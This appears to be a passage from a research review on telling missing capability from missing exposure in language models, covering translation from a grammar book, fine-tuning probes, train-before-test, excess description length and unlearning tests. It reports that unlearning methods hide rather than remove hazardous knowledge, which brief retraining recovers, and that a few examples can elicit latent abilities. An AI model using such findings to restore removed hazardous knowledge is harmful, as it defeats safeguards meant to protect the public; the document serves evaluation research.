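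New grammars don't remove *task familiarity*, practice with a task's format and question type. Deciding whether a grammar allows a string is a standard problem in computer science, so the models' training data probably included methods for solving it. As Petty, Hu and colleagues acknowledge, passing shows that a model can apply a known method to new material, but not that it can invent one. The scores are also a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

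### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to create a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English (*Cartridges*, 2025). Early results were well above zero but below those of a person who had studied the same materials with no prior knowledge of the language.

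It was not clear which part of the book helped. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their characters and words matched a reference translation:

| What the prompt contained | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
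|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples chosen to match each word of the test sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations take up over four times as much text as the examples but helped much less. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant effect beyond that.

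Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They invented pairs of languages and gave models a formal grammar for each pair but no example translations. On the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, GPT-5's translations were almost always exactly right. Accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached the several thousand rules a human language would need, and it fell noticeably on sentences longer than 20 words.

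The two results are compatible. GPT-5 is a newer model, and its rules were formal and complete, whereas the Kalamang book describes the language in prose for linguists. The invented grammars also listed a translation for every word. Aycock and colleagues had removed the word pairs from their explanations-only prompt, so Gemini had to work without most of the dictionary. GPT-5's success shows that a model can translate from rules and a dictionary without sample sentences, but not that it can learn a real language from a linguist's explanations.

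A model may also score well on Kalamang translation while using little grammar. *DISCO* (2026) describes a system that handles an eight-word Kalamang phrase by splitting it into three groups and looking up the words in each. This approach is easier when translating into English because, as *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out, a model that knows English well can build a sensible sentence from the meanings of the words alone. Translating into Kalamang is therefore a better test of whether the model learned the language.

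In the tests with invented languages, exposure also had an effect that the prompt did not remove. Petty, Goe and Linzen kept the grammar the same and changed only the script of the target language. GPT-5 did best with the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew script. When the Hebrew script included vowel marks, it never produced a fully correct translation. The prompt contained all the words, but the model had trouble copying and writing unfamiliar sequences of characters.

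Future models may be trained on Kalamang, since the grammar book and the test are public. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the test but prints no sample questions, to avoid leaking them into future training data. Newly generated grammars are safer, because testers can replace them for every new model.

### Failures that the prompt can cause

The format of a test can overload a small model. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same skill in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they either showed the model two sentences and asked it to answer 1 or 2, which is more demanding, or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

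Models generally scored lower in the demanding format, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for three of the four skills. Hu and Frank also followed two skills over the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the gap narrowed for both.

A comparison of small and large models can therefore exaggerate how much the skill itself depends on size. Hu and Frank didn't test few-shot prompts, but a prompt full of rules and examples probably makes demands similar to those they tested. Simpler formats have a drawback too. Elhelo and colleagues found that models often can't produce a fact they can pick out from a list.

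A prompt may also supply all the information but require a second skill. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model sees ABC change to ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell had models solve the puzzles with a reshuffled alphabet. Performance fell, and they concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Testing the counting separately, or allowing the tool, would help show which skill was missing.

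Longer prompts don't always help. A prompt of about 800 words, with examples matched to each word, gave better translations into Kalamang than the whole book, which is over 100 times as long. Aycock and colleagues suggest that useful sentences may be harder to find among so much other text, although they found no significant link between length and score when they compared the whole book with its two parts. RELIC's grammars are shorter, and they are difficult because the model has to combine many rules in the right order.

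Some skills need more information than a prompt can hold. The Kalamang word list, sentence pairs and a long excerpt from the book are together too long for Llama 3 models. The whole book fits in Gemini's prompt, but it leaves out useful information. When Aycock and colleagues added 400 sentence pairs to a prompt that already contained the book's sentences and a word list, Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 34.7 to 40.7, and its score for translating into English rose from 34.7 to 46.6. A low score with only the book in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks capacity.

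The same material can affect a model differently in training than in a prompt. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on the book's example sentences in about an hour on one processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 26.6 with those sentences in its prompt. Translating into English, Gemini scored higher, 33.1 to 28.6, probably because it was better at English.

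## Training the model briefly on the task

When a better prompt doesn't help, a tester can try a *small fine-tuning run*, which means training the model briefly on examples of the failed task and then testing it on new ones. If the model succeeds after training on a hundred examples, it almost certainly had the capacity and lacked exposure or practice. If it still fails, that is much weaker evidence of missing capacity, because the run may have been too short or badly set up.

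### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The method comes from Liu and colleagues, who called it *inoculation by fine-tuning*. They tried it on "challenge sets" that other researchers had built. These sets altered standard tests in ways that made models, but not people, do much worse. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different method, for keeping models from picking up unwanted traits during training.

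The tester takes a model trained on the original task and scores it on both the original test and the challenge test. The tester then trains it on a small number of challenge examples and scores it on both tests again. If the model now does well on both, its original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one contains an accidental clue to the answers.

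Most of their challenge sets used a task in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. These are the results for ESIM, a 2017 neural network far smaller than today's language models:

| Challenge set | What makes it different | Gap after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stayed high |
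| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change | Unaffected |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Unaffected |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Closed with 100 examples | Fell substantially |

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of ESIM's original training data. For the first two sets, the network apparently just had to learn to ignore an odd phrase. Misspellings stayed hard even for a version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter, so the way ESIM represented words was not the only obstacle.

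The numerical result looks too good, since a hundred examples are unlikely to teach a network arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that "neutral" was the right answer for 95% of those. Three rules that check only where these phrases occur get 82% of the 7,596 examples right, while guessing gets a third. ESIM probably learned similar rules, which hurt its performance on ordinary sentences.

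Something similar happened in a reading test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 examples, a network called BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap, but its performance on ordinary passages fell by 7%. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

### The share of the gap closed

Let $R$ be the model's score on the original task before the run, and let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be its scores on the failed task before and after. The share of the performance gap closed is

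$$S = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{R - C_0}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original task and 50% on the challenge set, and fine-tuning raises the challenge score to 77%. Fine-tuning has closed 27 points of the 30-point gap, so $S$ is 90%.

The reference score $R$ has to stay at its value from before the run. Otherwise, the gap could appear to close because the model got worse at the original task. For example, if fine-tuning raised the challenge score from 50% to 62% and lowered the original score from 80% to 62%, the two scores would be equal, but the model would have closed only 12 of the 30 points, or 40%.

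$S$ is unreliable when the gap is small. ESIM's score on the length-mismatch set was 2.5 points below its original score. On a test with 1,000 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is about half of a 2.5-point gap but only 4% of a 30-point gap.

### Controls for a small run

Some test items should follow a different template from the training items, because a model may learn the template instead of the task. For example, *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 could read pictures of ordinary clock faces, but it misread distorted faces and hands with arrowheads, both before and after fine-tuning.

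A model that can do the task may also fail on a new template if it trained on only one. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two games, one of them the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Models trained with one fixed wording of the instructions did badly when the wording changed, but varying the wording during training largely solved the problem. A tester should therefore train on several templates and hold back another for the test.

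The tester can look for shortcuts by checking how well a few simple rules do, as Liu and colleagues did with the numerical set. The tester should also count how often each answer occurs. In a challenge set about antonyms, every correct answer was "contradiction", so a model could score 100% by always giving that answer.

A model can also have its own bias toward one answer. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) measured this bias in models that look for security flaws in code, some of them fine-tuned for the task, and found values from −85.5 to +94.8 percentage points. Separate accuracy scores for flawed and sound code would reveal the bias.

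Checking the model's score on the original task catches shortcuts that damage other abilities, but that score can also fall because the model trained for too long. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models got worse at following instructions the longer they trained on a new task. If the score falls, the tester should repeat the run with fewer passes through the data before concluding that the two tasks conflict.

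The run should also use training sets of several sizes. Liu and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so any change in score between sizes came mainly from the added examples. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the run ended too early.

Finally, the tester should try several training settings before accepting a failure, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Many testers use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a model learned to classify prompts by safety. With the learning rate that the researchers had chosen in advance, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower than with its best rate, while ordinary fine-tuning lost only 0.2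 points. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) argues that plain LoRA may do as well as its newer variants once researchers tune the rate.

Liu and colleagues tried several rates and reported whichever gave the best challenge score. This makes the failures they found more convincing, but it may also make the successes look slightly better than they were.

### Why a failed run is weak evidence

Tasks differ widely in how much data they need. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy rose almost at once on some tasks, but barely moved at first on others before climbing sharply. The model's starting accuracy did not reliably predict which tasks would be slow. A tester who stopped at 100 examples could have wrongly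 concluded that the model could not learn the slow ones.

Je and Raffel developed a way to use 32 labelled examples to predict how much data a task needs, without any fine-tuning. They run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled items, find the 10% it is least confident about, and label 32 of those. They then compute the gradient for each labelled example, which is the direction in which training on that example would push the parameters. When these directions agree, the task usually needs less data.

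They convert this agreement into a predicted area $a$ under the task's learning curve. The vertical axis runs from the starting score (0) to the best attainable score (1). The horizontal axis, $x$, runs from no examples (0) to 5,000 (1) on a logarithmic scale. The predicted curve is

$$\hat f(x) = x^{(1-a)/a}$$

With 100 examples, $x$ is about 0.54. A task with an area of 0.8 should then be about 86% of the way to its best score, and a task with an area of 0.3 only about 24%. A poor result with 100 examples is therefore useful evidence about the first task but very weak evidence about the second. The average error in the predicted area was 0.086, compared with 0.391 for a baseline that assumes no improvement before 5,000 examples.

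The method assumes that the model will reach roughly its best score within 5,000 examples, and uses human performance to estimate that score. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, performance was still below 75% of the human level after 10,000 examples. A prediction can therefore show that a run was too short, but not that a longer one would succeed.

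Even after a long training run, a model can fail some of the examples it trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own training examples. On average, the models failed 15.3% of them, where failing an example meant choosing the right option in fewer than 20% of attempts. The models had trained on free-form answers but were tested on multiple-choice questions, so the change of format may explain some of these failures.

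Xue and colleagues identify five causes, including contradictory examples, conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, and too little training on rare patterns. A model may also lack background knowledge that the new examples require. In that case it needs more background material, which Xue and colleagues provide through further pretraining, and it may not need a larger network.

A model's failure to learn a task from brief training can be misleading, because the same model may learn it after more pretraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in pretraining and gave each the same short course of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded correct answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. A version that had trained on 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 percentage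 points on average. A version that had trained on 3,896 billion tokens started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points.

Both versions had the same design and number of parameters, so the early one did not fail for lack of capacity. The starting score also did not predict how much a version would improve with training. Of two versions that started at 3.5%, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

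Reinforcement learning is a hard test for a weak model, because a model that almost never answers correctly has almost nothing to learn from. But ordinary fine-tuning produced a similar pattern across the saved versions. Mao and colleagues use the term *reachability* for what a model can attain from its current state with a given training method and budget. A small training run measures reachability, which depends on everything the model has already learned.

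Similarly, the two small Gemma 3 models didn't improve after fine-tuning on RELIC's grammars, but this doesn't show that models of their size can't learn the task.

### Giving every model the same practice

Fine-tuning can also correct comparisons between models. One model may beat another only because its developer trained it more on that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes removing this advantage by training every model on the same task data before testing it, a method researchers now call *train-before-test*.

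They tested 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

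Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, $C$ is pretraining compute, and $c_e$ is the point where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems before testing them on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

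Further tests suggest that newer models did better on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they had more knowledge. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant advantage on them. When the researchers instead listed the options and had the model pick one, newer models showed an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each answer text, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared.

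The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the 600,000 problems contain about 200 million tokens, enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. The result suggests that the older models lacked relevant data, but not that they could already do the problems. Telling whether fine-tuning taught them mathematics or only the format requires a measure of how much they learned, such as excess description length, which is the number of bits of generalizable information a model absorbs during fine-tuning.

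Giving the models the same amount of training on the task also lowered the scale at which *emergence* appeared. Emergence means that models score at chance up to some scale and above chance beyond it. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about $10^{22}$ pretraining operations, the scale of the model Pythia 6.9B. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M.

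After brief training on the task, a model with about a seventeenth of the computation could do better than chance. The logarithm of computation alone then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Snell and colleagues also found in 2024 that fine-tuning moves the point of emergence, and they used this shift to build a forecasting formula called the emergence law.

Train-before-test may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that the current system has no stable outcome. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test produces exactly one stable outcome, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. But suitable training data may not exist, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

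### Practice with one labelled example

The choice of fine-tuning data can affect the result as much as the choice of model. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose *test-time reinforcement learning alignment*, which needs only one labelled example.

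First, the model repeatedly attempts a single problem and earns a reward for correct answers, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the solutions. It writes 32 responses to each question, and those that give the most common answer earn the reward as if they were correct.

Using a different labelled example changed accuracy on MATH-500 by less than one point. Models trained on half of the test questions did almost as well on the other half, which eases the concern that training on test questions is cheating. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

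The labelled example can be essential. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped training on it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers always earn the reward. With both steps, Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%.

Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all the models received the same amount of training on the task, the gap nearly disappeared.

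The same pattern appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its published score on MATH-500 was 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for a version trained further on reasoning. After practice, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. The original model's improvement closed 81% of the initial gap, and the gap narrowed further because the other version scored below its published result. The published scores came from other papers, whose test settings may have differed, so they may not be exactly comparable with the scores after practice.

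*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that format matters. Qwen's original models scored much lower with the official chat template than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already achieved without the template.

Wu and colleagues also found evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized part of the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It did not do this for any problem on a test released after the model. The original Qwen model and the models derived from it may therefore reach similar scores partly because training helps them all recall the same memorized solutions.

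Random rewards are a useful control because they carry no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to memorization, and found no reliable gain from random rewards on newly generated calculations.

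Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems. Random rewards raised OLMo-2's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points early in the final, more specialized phase of its pretraining, but by only 4.3 points just before that phase, and they lowered accuracy at some later stages. When random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones, the model probably learns little from the rewards about how to solve the problems.

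Wang and Heckel advise against majority voting for writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign that they are correct. Majority voting also reinforces any mistake that a model makes most of the time.

### What remains after equal practice

After equal training on the task, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, still kept a consistent lead over the original Qwen models. The tests capped answers at 3,072 tokens, which may have understated that lead because the distilled models tend to reason at length. The distilled models were the same size as the originals, so their lead came from what they had learned, not from greater capacity.

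A larger comparison suggests that most of the remaining differences have a common source. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests. They measured how well the tests' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two tests agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%.

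A single statistical factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before. Models with more pretraining computation generally scored higher on this factor. Among models without instruction training, how well a model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning was also a good predictor of its ranking afterward, so fine-tuning probably didn't create the agreement among scores.

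Zhang and colleagues call what this comparison measures *potential*. It probably looks more uniform in their results than it would across all possible tasks. They left out six tests because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and some of those tests might have revealed limits on capacity. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

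The differences that remain between models after brief training on the task are better attributed to potential than to capacity. Pretraining computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a factor that tracks it reflects both size and data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after equal training on the task. The two had used similar amounts of pretraining computation. Llama 2 70B had almost nine times as many parameters, but Llama 3 8B made up for its smaller size by training on far more data.

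Across saved versions of OLMo-2, which have the same size and design, what a short training run could achieve also changed enormously as pretraining continued. A high score after brief training shows that a model has the capacity for the task, but a low score may still reflect what the model learned, or failed to learn, earlier.

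## Telling revealed ability from newly taught ability

When a model passes a task only after training, the training may have brought out an ability it already had (*elicitation*) or given it one it lacked (*teaching*). The comparison of older and newer models on GSM8K did not settle which had happened. The distinction also matters for safety, because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one usually takes much more data.

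Accuracy alone can't show whether training taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. Two models might both score 25% on a four-option test before training and 80% after it, even though only one knew the material beforehand. The number of training examples is a better clue, but examples differ in how much information they contain, and a long worked solution contains far more than the single letter "B". Researchers have therefore tried to measure that information directly, to restrict how many parameters can change, and to test models on material that the training left out.

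### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much generalizable information a model absorbs from a training set. They start from the model's loss on an example, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A probability of 25% is a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 93% is a loss of about 0.1 bits. Excess description length (EDL) takes three steps to calculate:

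1. During the first pass through the data, record the loss on each example before the model trains on it, and add up these losses.
2. Finish the training, with more passes if they help, and measure the average loss on new examples from the same source.
3. Multiply that final loss by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the first total.

If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, $n$ is the number of examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final test loss, then

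$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose Alice has the questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions and an identical copy of the model. Alice sends the answers one at a time, and both of them train on each answer as it arrives. The first total is the number of bits she has to send. Some of those bits describe details that don't help with new questions. The final test loss estimates how many, and EDL is the number left after subtracting them.

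Suppose a model trains on four examples with losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and its final test loss is 0.1. The losses add up to 2.7 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.1 leaves 2.3 bits. A second model trains on 1,000 examples while its loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.1. Its losses average 1.05 bits, for a total of about 1,050, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves about 950 bits. Both models started at 2.0 and finished at 0.1, but the second absorbed about 400 times as much information.

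As the training set grows, EDL per example falls when training elicits an ability, but at first rises when training teaches one. If the first model trained on 1,000 examples and its loss stayed at 0.1 after the second example, its EDL would still be 2.3 bits, but its EDL per example would fall from 0.58 to 0.0023 bits. If the second model stopped after 500 examples, its loss would be about 1.05 and its EDL about 238 bits, or 0.48 per example, compared with 0.95 after 1,000 examples.

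A small EDL is evidence of elicitation only if the model improved. A model that learns nothing and keeps a loss of 2.0 throughout has an EDL of zero.

### How the measure behaves in simple cases

Training on random answers gives an EDL of about zero, even if the model memorizes them all. With four equally likely options, each answer takes 2 bits to encode, so 1,000 answers take 2,000 bits. Memorizing them doesn't help with new questions, so the final loss is still 2 bits, and subtracting 2 bits for each of the 1,000 answers leaves zero. Testers can shuffle the answers in the training set as a control. EDL can be negative if a model trains for so long that it becomes confidently wrong about new questions.

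A single example can be enough if the model already has a short list of possible methods. Suppose it has eight equally likely interpretations of a task, and each gives a different answer to the first example. The correct answer then has a probability of 1/8 and a loss of 3 bits. Once the model has seen that answer, only one interpretation is left, and the model can answer every later question. EDL is 3 bits, no matter how much accuracy improves. A yes-or-no example supplies at most 1 bit on average, so choosing among eight interpretations would take about three such examples.

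Other abilities consist of many separate pieces. Suppose a task involves $K$ concepts, the model learns each from one example, and knowing a concept lowers the loss on questions about it by $\Delta$ bits. Let $r = n/K$ be the average number of training examples per concept. If the examples come in random order, the analysis by Donoway and colleagues gives an expected EDL per example of about

$$\Delta \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-r} - r\,e^{-r}}{r}$$

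With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, this is 0.09 bits after 10 examples, 0.60 after 179 and 0.20 after 1,000. The value starts low because the model knows too few concepts to do well on most test questions, so the final loss is high and the subtraction removes nearly everything. It falls later because most new examples repeat concepts the model has already learned.

A falling curve alone does not establish elicitation, because the curve eventually falls even when training teaches something new. A tester who began with 200 examples in this case would see only the decline, so the smallest training sets have to be small enough to reveal an early rise.

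Learning the format can hide that rise. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", the model learns the phrase within a few examples. On a task the model must be taught, EDL per example may then fall at first and rise only when it starts to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

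EDL also averages over all test questions, so it can understate learning that affects only a few of them. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of questions adds about 0.02 bits per example.

EDL also depends on the training method. Models usually train on batches and update their parameters once per batch. If the model in the first case processed all four examples as one batch, each would have a loss of about 2.0, because no update would have happened yet. With the same final loss of 0.1, EDL would be 7.6 bits instead of 2.3. A lower learning rate can also raise EDL by slowing the early improvement. EDL values are therefore comparable only between runs that use the same training method. So far, the theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

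### Changing a few parameters, absorbing a few bits

Training that can change only a few of a model's parameters can't teach it much. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports experiments that trained randomly chosen parameters and left the rest unchanged. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and one with all its parameters fine-tuned, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

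A hundred parameters can hold enough information to specify a format or a preference between answers, but far too little for a large body of new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 25 bytes, about the length of a short phrase. The estimate may not apply exactly to a few parameters trained on their own, but even if each could use all 32 bits of a standard number, 100 of them would hold only 400 bytes.

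Most of the improvement from 100 parameters must therefore come from what the model had already learned. The source of the remaining improvement is less clear, because 10,000 parameters at 2 bits each could hold about 2.5 kilobytes, enough for some new facts.

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable results, and unlocking and teaching showed distinct patterns as the amount of information grew.

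Donoway and colleagues describe similar patterns in a preview of their experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. EDL per token fell steadily with more data when training elicited an existing ability, but rose at first when training taught a new one. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. For tasks that models had to be taught, the researchers first trained the models on a skill the tasks required, such as multiplication. The tasks then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers added the skill themselves, this result links the pattern directly to prior ability.

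EDL can also help predict when LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, will do worse than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA did worse when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, or about 1 bit for teaching. If LoRA added 10,000 parameters, the thresholds would be about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and at least 10,000 bits for teaching. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

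### Testing facts that the training left out

A simpler method is to train a model on some facts and test it on unrelated ones. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if training on the first date improves the model's answer about the second, the model had probably stored the second date already.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to test *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. They count a fact as removed only if the model's parameters would not be predictably different had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model has lost that fact only if its parameters would look the same had the year been 1949.

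Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions about the supposedly removed facts, and tested it on 157 others. The questions covered the years of 20th-century events, general academic knowledge and hazardous topics. When the facts came from pretraining and unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, the model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

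This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so only the part above that reflects knowledge, and the recovery would be about 81%. Even so, unlearning had clearly hidden most of the facts without removing them.

Deeb and Roger also checked that training on one set of facts didn't reveal the other. They invented pairs of names and birth years and trained a model on some of them. Its best score on the remaining pairs, which it had never seen, was 31.2%, close to chance. When they first fine-tuned the model on all the birth years and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. Tests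 that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

In a harder test, they trained a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden years was 35% and returned to 83% after retraining. A model that fails this test may still have stored the facts. If it hid each one in a different place, retraining on some would not bring back the rest. The method is also hard to apply to skills, because a skill such as programming can't easily be divided into unrelated halves.

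### Training on a model's own answers

Training can't supply missing answers if all the answers come from the model itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use this idea in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that fit together according to the model, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score of a set of labels $D$ is

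$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. $I(D)$ is needed because a set in which every label is "true" would be easy to predict.

The search usually starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the model labels another example based on those already labeled, and the procedure fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true. The procedure keeps the new label if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, which helps the search recover from a poor start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

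Without examples, the Llama 3 models that Wen and colleagues tested were often no better than guessing. After training on their own labels, they judged solutions to math problems and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions as well as models trained on correct labels did. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, they were right 80% of the time, again matching models trained on correct labels. The researchers estimated human accuracy on this task at 60%. The results seemed too good to be true, so the researchers reran the method on a file with the correct labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with different code and a different model.

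The method uses some outside information. The prompt names the property to judge, and the tester supplies the rule that two different answers can't both be true. Neither reveals which answers are correct, so the results are strong evidence that the models already had the ability.

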